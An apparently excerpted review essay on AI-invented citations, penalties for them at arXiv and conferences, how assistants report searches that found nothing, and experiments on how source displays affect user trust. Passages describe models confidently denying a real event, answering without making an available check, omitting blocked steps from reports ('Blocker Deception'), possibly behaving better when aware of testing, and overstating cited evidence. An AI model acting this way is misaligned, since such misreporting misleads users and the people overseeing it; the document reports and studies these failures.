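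The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. Topaz and colleagues do not attribute every case to AI, because paper mills, which sell fake research, and deliberate manipulation could also be causes.

The *Lancet* audit's figure of one paper in 458 is about 0.2%. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with a hallucinated reference had risen by at least two percentage points in every collection, including PubMed Central. Much of this roughly tenfold gap is probably due to the audit's exclusion of about 28 million references that had no code, since an invented reference may well have none. The audit's count is therefore more useful for judging particular papers than for estimating how common hallucinated references are.

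Denny and colleagues applied an even stricter standard in computing education. They started with 464 suspicious references: 239 had titles that Semantic Scholar could not match, and 225 listed authors that did not match ACM's records. They classified a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no valid record of it and it contained verifiably false details. Only 30 of the 464, or about 6%, met this standard.

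One of the 30 references gave a real title from the 2023 proceedings of SIGCSE, a computing-education conference, but listed four wrong authors and a first page of 974. No paper in that volume starts on page 974. This is stronger evidence than a failed search because a conference volume has a complete table of contents, so it is one of the few sources where not finding an item justifies concluding that it doesn't exist. Under the strict standard, an invented reference to an obscure report would not count if nobody could disprove any of its details.

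| Study | What counts as an invented reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | No single reference; the rise in unmatched titles since 2022 | About 146,932 in 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | A manual search finds no such paper, or a similar one that differs in at least two key details | 295 of 17,842 papers |
| Topaz and colleagues | The code does not match the reference, and databases lack the title | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers |
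| Denny and colleagues | Manual searches fail, and some details are verifiably false | 30 references in 14 papers |

### Dead links and invented links

AI systems often cite web addresses instead of academic papers, and an address that no longer works may once have led to a real page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a way to distinguish these dead links from hallucinated ones. A program first tries to open the link. If this fails, it looks for the address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that the page existed, so the link is dead. If there is no copy, the method classes the link as hallucinated.

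Among ten systems, mostly from 2025, between 5% and 18% of links failed, and between 3% and 13% both failed and had no archived copy. The causes differed between systems. About 10.1% of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent failed, but only 3.5% had no archived copy, so most of its bad links had once worked. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, 18.5% of links failed and 13.3% had no archived copy. A more recent search index could fix dead links, but it would not stop a model from inventing addresses.

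An archived copy is good evidence that a page existed, but a missing copy is weaker evidence that it didn't, because the archive does not cover the whole web. The paper calls its rates of hallucinated links "conservative lower bounds", but according to a footnote, real pages that the archive never copied count as hallucinated, which raises the rates. A real address with a typing error would also have no copy. The rates may still be too low overall, because the method leaves out pages that block automated visitors, but the paper does not show that they are.

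The researchers also released a tool, urlhealth, that lets a model check its own links and replace bad ones. It cut the share of failed links from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between 10% and 20% of links remained "unknown", mostly because websites blocked the tool or required payment. When the researchers opened 600 of these in an ordinary browser, 89% were live or merely blocked, so it would have been wrong to label them "broken".

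### Penalties at arXiv and at conferences

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that arXiv could ban authors from posting for a year. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). Such evidence can include references to nonexistent papers or a chatbot's leftover remarks to the user.

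arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explained the procedure to CERN Courier (2026). An algorithm identifies suspicious papers, and readers can report others. After the year is over, an author can ask to return, but may have to submit work that has already passed peer review, typically three papers, before the restrictions end. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, except for people whose names someone added without their consent and members of very large collaborations. Dietterich told Nature that moderators will consider appeals.

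The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference because they cited works that do not exist. An automated system flagged references during final checks, and senior organizers reviewed each one to confirm that the work did not exist. The rule applies whether a person or a language model wrote the reference. After a meeting with ACL's executive, the organizers added that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

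ACL's statement does not give the number of flags the organizers overturned, so outsiders cannot estimate how accurate its automated system was. The statement also does not name the system. One of the four program chairs, David Jurgens, developed HalRef, the tool that flagged 53 of 71 valid references in the test by Badalova and Mayr. If ACL used HalRef or a similar tool, human review was essential to catch false flags.

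ICLR, a machine-learning conference, treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects papers that contain them. EMNLP, a language-processing conference, uses a broader standard, according to an announcement by its contractor GPTZero. Organizers will examine the references that GPTZero's software flags, but they may reject a paper for "any unverifiable reference" and bar its authors from the 2026 and 2027 conferences. A real but obscure report can be unverifiable. The announcement also says the check targets references that "do not exist in academic databases", which is true of many real works.

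When the invented references in NeurIPS 2025 papers became public, the conference had not decided how to respond. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, asks whether the conference should retract such papers or let their authors correct them, and what one invented reference implies about the rest of a paper.

Dietterich replies that arXiv "can't trust anything" in a paper whose authors did not check what the model wrote. 4gravitons (2026), a physics blog, also supports the ban. ACL argues that invented references mislead later researchers and spread through the literature. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence linking hallucinated references to poor quality, since manuscripts rejected by arXiv's moderators had 4.5 times the rate of such references found in accepted ones. But they also found that most affected papers contain only a few hallucinated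 references among many real ones. Neither finding shows how often the results of such papers are wrong.

In a paper that ACL published at the same 2026 conference, Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties. They argue that an invented reference does not prove that an author used AI, because the author may have copied a false entry from Google Scholar. They would give authors checking tools before submission and let them correct errors afterwards. But they agree that anyone who cites a nonexistent paper has not consulted the original. A false Google Scholar entry is therefore a better defence against a charge of unchecked AI use, which is arXiv's standard, than against a charge of carelessness.

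Experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approve of arXiv's ban but raise another objection, that it may be impossible to enforce at scale. Before the ban, arXiv's moderators were already stopping some papers with nonexistent references, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of such references got through. The moderators' workload has since grown, and arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

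At about 30 references per paper, the average in the data from Zhao and colleagues, that is 1.26 million references a month. If 0.39% are invented, about 4,900 are fake. A checker that caught 94% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of valid references would flag about 4,600 fakes and 12,600 valid references. That 1% is far lower than the rate for any of the five tools in the test. If the checker's errors were independent, about a quarter of papers with 30 valid references would have at least one flagged. A rule that punishes authors for a single bad reference therefore needs people to check the flags.

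These people also need a standard that does not treat an unsuccessful search as proof. The details that Denny and colleagues looked for, such as an impossible page number, meet a high standard. So does a DOI that leads to an unrelated paper, if no work with the cited title can be found. For other flags, the organizers could ask the author for a copy of the source, which someone who has cited a real but unindexed report can usually supply. ACL's statement does not mention giving authors a chance to respond before their papers were rejected.

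## What a model should say when its search finds nothing

Chatbots and research agents answer in sentences rather than fixed verdicts such as "not enough information", so they can describe a missing source in several ways. Suppose someone asks a company's AI assistant whether the Lyon office opened in 2019, and the assistant has no document that confirms it. The assistant could give any of five reports, each of which needs different evidence.

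| Report | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The sources contradict this | "No. The annual report gives the opening date as February 2020." | The assistant has read a passage that cannot be true if the claim is true. |
| I searched these places and found nothing | "I searched the press releases from 2018 to 2020 and found no opening date." | The search ran, it covered those documents, and the assistant read what it returned. |
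| I did not search | "I haven't looked this up." | The assistant made no search. |
| My search failed | "I tried to check the annual report, but the file wouldn't open." | The assistant tried to search, and an error or a missing file stopped it. |
| I believe this from training | "I think it opened in 2019, but I have no source for that." | The model has no document for the answer, but is right often enough on such questions for the answer to be useful. |

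Only a contradiction or a completed search is evidence about the opening date. A search that crashed or never ran would have found nothing whether the claim was true or false, so it doesn't change how likely the claim is. A sentence such as "There is no record of the office opening in 2019" hides this difference, because an assistant could write it after a thorough search, a failed search or no search at all. Most readers would probably assume the search was thorough.

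A model can also combine these reports: "The annual report wouldn't open. I think the office opened in 2019, but I have no source for that." This gives the user a likely answer and a reason to check it. Software could verify the model's first sentence against the system's log, which records the searches that ran and the files that failed to open. The second sentence is harder to verify because the model has no record of the training documents behind its answer.

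### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in a raid on Caracas. Hours later, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a CJR article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, recounts in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT also attributed the confusion to "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation".

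Perplexity said the question's premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records". Claude and Google's chatbot did better. Claude first said it had no information about such an event, then searched the web and found the news.

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because a language model isn't trained on events after its training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT that Wired used. The Tow Center disagreed. When it asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the wrong answers occurred because ChatGPT was inconsistent about when it searched.

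Searching the web takes time and computing power, so chatbots don't do it for every question. An automated router decides when to search, and the companies don't disclose how it works. A Perplexity spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the question had triggered a "likely fraud" flag. CJR explains that the system therefore gave the question fewer computing resources, and the answer may have come from old data. Marcus found that ChatGPT's error had apparently been corrected within a couple of hours, and thought OpenAI had patched it. These few retests are not enough to tell whether OpenAI patched the error or the question was just routed differently the next time.

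The cutoff and the missed search explain why ChatGPT didn't have the news, but not why it answered "no". It could have said that it had no information after September 2024. To deny the raid, it had to make the closed-world assumption, treating training data that were 16 months out of date as a complete record of events up to the day of the question. Training data that end in 2024 cannot contain reports of a raid in 2026, so the absence of such reports is not evidence of whether the raid took place.

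ChatGPT did have one legitimate reason for doubt, because foreign troops very rarely capture a sitting president. But the user's question was evidence that it had happened. Suppose the chance of such a capture was 1 in 1,000, and people are 200 times as likely to ask about one that has happened as about one that hasn't. Being asked would then raise the probability to about 17%. That isn't enough to confirm the event, but it makes a denial reckless and a search worthwhile.

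Perplexity's answer sounded like the result of a completed search. It denied that an invasion had taken place and added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". The date qualified only the statement about his presidency, so CJR is too generous when it cites the date to call the whole answer technically accurate. CJR also worries that such answers will persuade users that someone has manipulated them, though it offers no data on how often this happens. Its main complaint is that the companies advertise live search, so failing to use it on a plain question about current events is "a product defect".

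### False premises and missing documents

Perplexity treated the question as one with a false premise. In fact the premise was true, and the evidence was missing from whatever material the system used. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, test how RAG systems handle both situations. Their program, UAEval4RAG, generates six kinds of unanswerable request for any evidence store:

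- Underspecified: "Is a pet allowed?", with no location given.
- False presupposition: a question about the opening date of the first Disney resort in Georgia, which does not exist.
- Nonsensical: "How do I turn purple into time?"
- Modality-limited: a request for a photo, put to a system that handles only text.
- Safety-concerned: a request that could cause harm if the system fulfilled it.
- Out-of-database: a relevant question that the store cannot answer.

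To create an out-of-database request, the program takes key phrases from the store, finds recent news articles about them, and has a language model write a question and answer from each article. It keeps the question only if the passages it retrieves from the store don't contain the answer. The question therefore has an answer that the store apparently lacks, and a system that denied its premise would usually be wrong. A system would be right, however, to deny that Georgia has a Disney resort. If a store mentions neither the news event nor any resort in Georgia, a system can't tell the two cases apart by searching for a matching passage. It also needs some indication that its list of resorts is complete and its news coverage is not.

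The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro, which are now old models. They gave acceptable responses to 77% to 97% of the out-of-database requests, compared with 17% to 70% of the underspecified ones. The scores distinguish between answers, requests for clarification and refusals, but do not measure whether a refusal correctly explains what the system searched or why it found nothing.

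Peng and colleagues also compared three prompts, and prompt 3 produced the most refusals. Unlike most TriviaQA questions, MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several documents.

| Prompt | TriviaQA: correct answers | TriviaQA: acceptable responses to unanswerable requests | MuSiQue: correct answers | MuSiQue: acceptable responses to unanswerable requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 88.0% | 53.2% | 49.0% | 61.7% |
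| Prompt 2 | 88.4% | 84.3% | 44.0% | 85.8% |
| Prompt 3 | 74.8% | 83.0% | 16.0% | 88.0% |

Prompt 2 improved the handling of unanswerable requests by 24 to 31 points and cost at most 5 points of correct answers. On MuSiQue, going from prompt 2 to prompt 3 gained another 2.2 points but cost 28. Peng and colleagues combine the two measures into a joint score:

joint score = w × correct answers + (1 − w) × acceptable responses

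They set w at 0.7 and advise each operator to choose their own value. On MuSiQue, prompt 3 beats prompt 2 only if w is below about 0.07, so an operator would prefer it only if they cared almost nothing about correct answers. On TriviaQA, prompt 2 is better on both measures. A modest instruction to admit ignorance can be well worth including, but a very strict one mostly suppresses good answers.

### Answering without making the check

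A model can also fail to run a check that it knows is available. Bronder (2026) measured this in *Why Didn't It Check?* using small artificial tables. In one type of task, the table lists five candidates, and a candidate qualifies only if every field reads "YES". The model has to name the only candidate that qualifies, or answer "not established" if there isn't exactly one. One field that could affect the answer reads "NOT_SUPPLIED". The model can retrieve the missing value with a single tool call, and its instructions prohibit assumptions.

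A program detects unsupported answers by trying every permitted value in the missing field. If the correct answer changes with the value, nobody could know it without making the call, so a model that names a candidate has made an unsupported claim. The program doesn't use the true value, so it flags lucky guesses as well as errors. This test implements the logical definition of an unsupported claim (R ⊭ c).

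Qwen3-32B, an open model, tried to retrieve the missing value in 469 of 512 responses, but in 33 it named a candidate without checking. In one case its reasoning included the possibility that the missing field could make a second candidate qualify, but it then excluded that candidate because it couldn't confirm a "YES". It treated missing information as a "no", as ChatGPT did with the raid on Caracas, but Qwen3-32B's instructions had explicitly stated that "NOT_SUPPLIED" means unknown, not false.

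Bronder then continued each of the 33 conversations in three ways:

- When the tool returned evidence against the answer, the model withdrew it in all 33 cases.
- When the tool returned evidence for the answer, the model kept it in all 33 cases.
- When the tool returned no information, the model kept its unsupported answer in all 33 cases.

Another turn in the conversation therefore did not help without new evidence. In a separate experiment with 64 cases, a program made the tool call whenever it detected an unsupported answer. It detected 21, of which 10 were wrong and 11 were right by luck. The model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the other 11. An evaluation that measured only accuracy would have passed those 11 answers even though they were unsupported. The near-even split does not show how often unsupported answers are right elsewhere, because Bronder gave every table two hidden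 versions, one that made the answer right and one that made it wrong.

Google's Gemma 4 made the tool call in all 512 of its responses. It may have been responding to the missing value, or it may simply call a tool whenever one is available. Testing it on tables with nothing missing would distinguish these explanations, but Bronder did not do so. Qwen's share of unsupported answers ranged from about 5% to 33% between experiments, so its figures aren't a general error rate. The detection method also requires a list of possible values for the missing fact, which exists for a yes-or-no field but not for most questions people ask a chatbot.

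Agents that work with real files may not tell the user when they couldn't check something. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement of two models, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Suppose a user asks an agent to check the Lyon office's opening date against the annual report, and the file is missing. If the agent replies "The office opened in 2019", the date may be right, but the user will believe that the agent checked it.

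OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so the models can report obstacles but don't do so reliably by default. According to the system card's overview, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. If it behaves better when it recognizes a test, it may omit obstacles more often in ordinary use than in tests.

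### Qualifications that disappear

When a search finds relevant documents, a model can still overstate what they show. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied conclusions that have some support in the cited documents but are stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. They call this smoothing. In one report about AI systems that keep learning, an agent concluded that protection for old knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", even though the documents it cited also contained evidence that permanent freezing works.

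A checker that looks for one supporting passage will accept such a claim. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had one model search the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another search them for exceptions, limits and counterevidence. A judge then compared the conclusion with both sets of evidence and rated it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. They treat conclusions rated 3 or higher as materially misleading.

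Across four sets of research questions, 23% to 32% of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had such a rating, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The true shares may be lower. Two people rated a sample of 73 conclusions, and the study compared one person's ratings with the judge's. Of the conclusions that the judge rated 3 or more, that person gave only 62% a 3 or more. The ranking of systems is probably more reliable than the percentages, because the gaps between the best and the worst are so large.

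One cause is that the agents often don't open the pages they cite. On one set of questions, Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the pages it didn't open, Luna had only search excerpts, with a median length of 585 characters, so it would have missed any qualification further down the page.

The researchers then gave both models the full text of the documents they had cited, instructions to match the strength of each conclusion to the evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions rated 3 or higher.

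| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full text of the cited documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full text and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Telling a model to be careful did little for Luna when it had only excerpts, because it couldn't report limitations that the excerpts left out. Providing the full text without that instruction was not enough either. By doing both, Singha Roy and colleagues cut the share of misleading conclusions by more than half. The rewritten conclusion about learning systems recommended protecting old knowledge by freezing it or using softer constraints.

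An agent should say "I searched and found no exceptions" only if it has read the pages where the exceptions would be. If it has seen only excerpts, it should say so, because a citation suggests to most readers that the agent has read the page.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies have published rules on this. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, said a model should express uncertainty where it could affect what the user does. They ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. ChatGPT's denial of the capture was a confident wrong answer, the worst of the five. But the ranking doesn't depend on where an answer came from, so a lucky guess ranks as high as a correct answer from a document. It also counts both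 "I searched and found nothing" and "I didn't search" as no answer.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should convey exactly as much confidence as it has and should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. The constitution also lists honesty about what one did and did not do among the habits of a good professional. An agent that couldn't open a file would therefore have to say so even if its answer was right. These rules come closer than OpenAI's ranking to requiring the five separate reports, although a model might fail to follow either document.

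### Denying, abstaining and answering from memory

A model that finds no source can deny a claim, decline to answer, or answer from memory. Each is sensible in some situations but causes problems in others.

Denying that an event happened protects people when the report is a hoax. If someone asks about a terrorist attack that never happened, "I can't confirm that" may leave them frightened, while a clear "no" is true and more useful. If a properly run search finds nothing about such a major event some hours after it was said to have happened, that is good evidence that it didn't. But a mistaken denial does more damage than an admission of ignorance. It gives the user a false belief and, if it blames misinformation as ChatGPT did, a reason to distrust accurate reports. A model that has not searched recent sources can almost never justify denying a recent event.

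Abstention suits settings where a wrong answer is dangerous or binding. For example, a hospital's assistant that declines to give a dose it cannot find avoids inventing one. But abstention can also withhold answers that the system could have given. This happened with prompt 3 on MuSiQue, and when GPT-6 Astra declined questions about satellite images without opening an image. An abstention that gives no reason also leaves the user without a next step. A user who reads only "I can't answer that" may conclude that no answer exists, when the problem was a file that wouldn't open and that they could have fixed.

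When a search finds nothing, a model can still give useful answers from memory, because its training covers many facts that don't change. If the search service is down, refusing to name the capital of Germany doesn't help the user. Even an uncertain recollection can give the user a name or a date to look up. But an unlabeled answer from memory looks like one the model has checked, and memory is least reliable for obscure facts and for anything that may have changed since the training cutoff.

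Simple arithmetic shows when an answer from memory is better than none. Let a right answer be worth 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −c, and let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering is worth p − (1 − p)c on average, which is more than 0 if

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (c = 1), the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm (c = 9), the threshold is 90%. Many tests don't penalize wrong answers (c = 0), so a model scores best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that such grading encourages models to guess instead of abstaining.

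Often the model can also search first. If it would otherwise answer from memory, finding the right answer raises the value from p − (1 − p)c to 1, a gain of (1 − p)(1 + c). With r as the chance that the search finds the answer and k as its cost, searching is worthwhile if

r × (1 − p) × (1 + c) > k

Suppose c = 4, r = 0.9 and k = 0.05. For the capital of Germany, with p = 0.999, the expected gain from searching is 0.0045, which is less than k, so the model may as well answer without searching. If someone asks, 16 months after the cutoff, whether a particular president is still in office, and 10% of presidents leave office each year, p is at most about 0.87 for "yes". The expected gain is then about 0.59, nearly twelve times k.

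A model that ignores the 16 months will set p close to 1 and skip the search. CJR suggests that chatbots may make a similar mistake when deciding whether to search, by wrongly inferring that their training data are enough. The decision to search should therefore depend on how quickly that kind of fact changes and how long ago the training data ended, as well as on the model's confidence.

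## How showing sources changes trust

A citation lets a reader check a claim, but a reader may also take its presence as proof and check nothing. That is risky, because cited pages often fail to support the claims attached to them. Experiments on this question usually describe their results as effects on "trust", a word that covers three different outcomes:

- Stated trust is the rating people give when asked how much they trust an answer.
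- Correct acceptance is how often people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Researchers can measure it only if they show participants both kinds.
- Checking is what people do with the sources, such as opening a link or reading a passage.

A display can improve one of these and worsen another. Suppose the company's assistant gives the wrong year for the opening of the Lyon office and adds a link. A user who doesn't open the link but trusts the answer more because of it is worse off than one who saw no link.

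### Valid, random and broken citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people through the online research platform Prolific. Each person asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had no citations, one or five. Some participants got citations to web pages that a search had found for the answer, and others got citations to pages chosen at random from other people's questions. Trust averaged 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The researchers did not vary whether the answers were correct.

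They conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their regression supports this less strongly than the abstract suggests. A valid citation raised trust by 0.39 points. A random one raised it by 0.27 points less, which is only about 0.13 points more than no citation and could easily be due to chance.

The penalty for random citations is doubtful. The citations appeared as numbers, and participants had to move the mouse over a number to see its web address. They did this for only 9.8% of the answers with citations. For the rest, valid and random citations looked identical. The few checked answers would have had to lose nearly three points each to lower the overall average by 0.27, but those with random citations still averaged 7.55. The penalty may therefore reflect differences between the groups of participants. The safest conclusion is that a number beside an answer slightly raises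 stated trust, and that people rarely check what it refers to.

Participants also reported less trust in answers whose citations they had checked. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to check. Checking may lower trust by revealing an irrelevant address. But distrust may also lead people to check, as the researchers' theory predicts. That theory draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means monitoring them less. A third factor, such as a skeptical temperament, could cause both. People who had checked a random citation did not rate later answers lower, which is some evidence against the first explanation. An experiment could separate the three explanations by requiring a random half of the participants to open the source.

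Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. Everyone read the same nine answers from Google's AI search, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, but the display differed between groups. Participants gave five ratings on a 7-point scale, including accuracy and believability, and the average was their stated trust. Adding references raised stated trust by 0.09 points, a reliable but tiny effect equal to about 1.5% of the scale's range.

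In some answers, Li and Aral replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust in these answers was 0.02 points lower than in answers with only valid links, which was not a statistically significant difference. Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are invented, but because they replaced only one link per answer, the result doesn't show how people react when every link is bad. People who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each page, but they showed no sign of noticing the bad links, even in the first answer, where they spent the most time.

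Two of the nine answers contained errors, although the experiment was not designed to vary accuracy. When asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google's AI recommended tax cuts and higher spending, which are measures against deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. When asked how often adults need vaccines, it limited a booster recommendation to people aged 19 to 26, although the article it cited gives a much wider age range. References significantly raised trust in the answer about inflation, but not in the one about vaccines.

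### Confidence labels

Another group in Li and Aral's study saw statements highlighted in green or orange. Green meant that Google had found content similar to the statement. Orange meant that it had found either differing content or nothing relevant, so the same color marked both contradicted and unsupported claims. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. People also spent about five seconds less on each page, so the highlighting seems to have discouraged the closer look that a warning should prompt.

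According to the abstract, highlighting lowers trust whether it signals high or low confidence. The study can't show this, because participants saw both colors or only orange, never only green. Trust was 0.34 points lower with only orange than with both. If each version appeared on about half of the answers, showing both colors would have left trust almost unchanged, and showing only orange would have caused nearly all of the fall. The lower trust may also have been justified, since the researchers used orange for claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online.

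In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) varied the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. They showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of an answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Half of the versions were wrong, including one that gave five times the usual starting dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answers came with source icons, a confidence label, both, or neither.

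People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who saw a confidence cue rated right answers 3.77 for accuracy on a 5-point scale and wrong answers 3.62. They also rated answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 and those marked as low-confidence 3.62, even though the researchers had assigned the cues regardless of accuracy. The cue therefore influenced ratings as much as whether the answer was right. Answers with source icons alone had the highest accuracy ratings of any group, but the difference was not significant. The display no longer affected trust once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. Participants saw screenshots and could not open the sources, so this experiment measures first impressions and not what people would conclude after checking.

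### Displays that help people check

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, let people open the sources and measured whether they reached the right answer. Each of 308 US adults answered eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI assistant that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. The table shows how often participants gave the right answer, and the last column averages the other two.

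| What the assistant showed | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Adding sources helped in every case, while explanations made people agree with the assistant more often whether it was right or wrong. But people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. For example, the assistant answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave population figures showing that Brazil has about half of the continent's people.

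The best display depends on how often the assistant is right. If it were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would be correct 74% of the time when shown both an explanation and sources, and 69% of the time when shown sources alone.

Sources helped people reject errors, but about two-thirds still accepted a wrong answer when it had sources and no explanation. In these cases, sources also raised people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. A study that measured only confidence could not have shown that people rejected more errors with sources.

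Participants opened a link in 22% to 28% of the tasks that had one. If the 10-point fall in agreement with wrong answers came only from these cases, opening a link must have changed participants' minds more than a third of the time. This is plausible, because 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer when its sources contradicted it. Another 29 wrote that they had rejected answers that had no sources. In this experiment, a lack of sources did not help identify wrong answers, since right and wrong answers lacked them equally often.

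The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so a person who opened one could often find an error in the answer. A page that repeated the error, like the blog post about the hot-dog-eating championship, would probably have made people more certain that the answer was right.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three aids for checking an AI's answers. They gave 162 US participants answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, and the third saw an explanation by a language model. The researchers left out articles for which people had barely used the aid, so the study doesn't show how often people would choose to check.

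Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the full article, 83.1% with the passages and 80.8% with the explanation, and these differences were not significant. But the groups made very different errors. Participants accepted 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5% of the answers respectively. Right answers that people accept count towards both acceptance and accuracy, so the difference between the two rates depends only on the wrong answers. If w is the share of wrong answers that people accept,

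acceptance − accuracy = 0.3 × w − 0.3 × (1 − w)

For the explanation group, the difference is 5.7 percentage points, so w is about 0.60. The table shows this calculation for all three groups, along with their average trust in the AI's answers on a 7-point scale and the time they took per correct judgment.

| Aid | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Stated trust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
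| Full article | 91% | 26% | 4.1 | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 84% | 19% | 4.3 | 33 seconds |
| Model's explanation | 98% | 60% | 5.4 | 25 seconds |

The group that reported the most trust was therefore the worst at catching errors. Overall accuracy did not show this because most answers were right, and people who accept nearly every answer will judge those correctly.

The researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway. Its explanations therefore don't fairly represent what a language model can do as a checker. Participants were told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The experiment shows the danger of presenting a model instructed to defend an answer as a neutral checker. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped.

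People who saw the passages rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for people who saw the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that participants may have rejected answers when the passages did not contain enough information to confirm them. If so, they treated missing support as error, as the automated judges with strict prompts did. A link from each passage to the full article would let people look further before rejecting an answer.

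*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed display with 26 researchers at NASA. Its interface splits an AI's answer into claims and matches them with claims and evidence in the source papers. It shows which of the answer's claims have no match and which relevant claims from the papers the answer omits. Each participant edited two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary interface that showed the source passage for a highlighted sentence.

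Researchers rated their trust in the AI at 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the ordinary interface, a medium-sized effect (0.44 standard deviations). But they edited the drafts about equally with both. On a scale where 1 means unchanged wording, the edited drafts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, and the difference was not significant. The study did not measure whether the edits were correct, so it can't show whether the lower trust was justified or whether the researchers fixed more errors with one interface than the other.

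Several features of the study could explain why the edits didn't change. Participants found PaperTrail harder to use, the system was slow, and the instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". With only 26 people, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

The next table separates the three outcomes across all six experiments.

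| Study | Stated trust | Correct acceptance | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Higher with citations | Not measured | Mouse moved over a citation for 9.8% of cited answers |
| Li and Aral | Higher with references, lower with highlighting | Not measured | More time per page with references, less with highlighting |
| Warren and colleagues | Small differences between displays | Right answers rated only slightly higher than wrong ones | Not possible |
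| Kim and colleagues | Not measured, but confidence rose with sources | Better with sources | Link opened in 22% to 28% of tasks |
| Irons and colleagues | Highest with explanations | Fewest errors caught with explanations, most with passages | Required |
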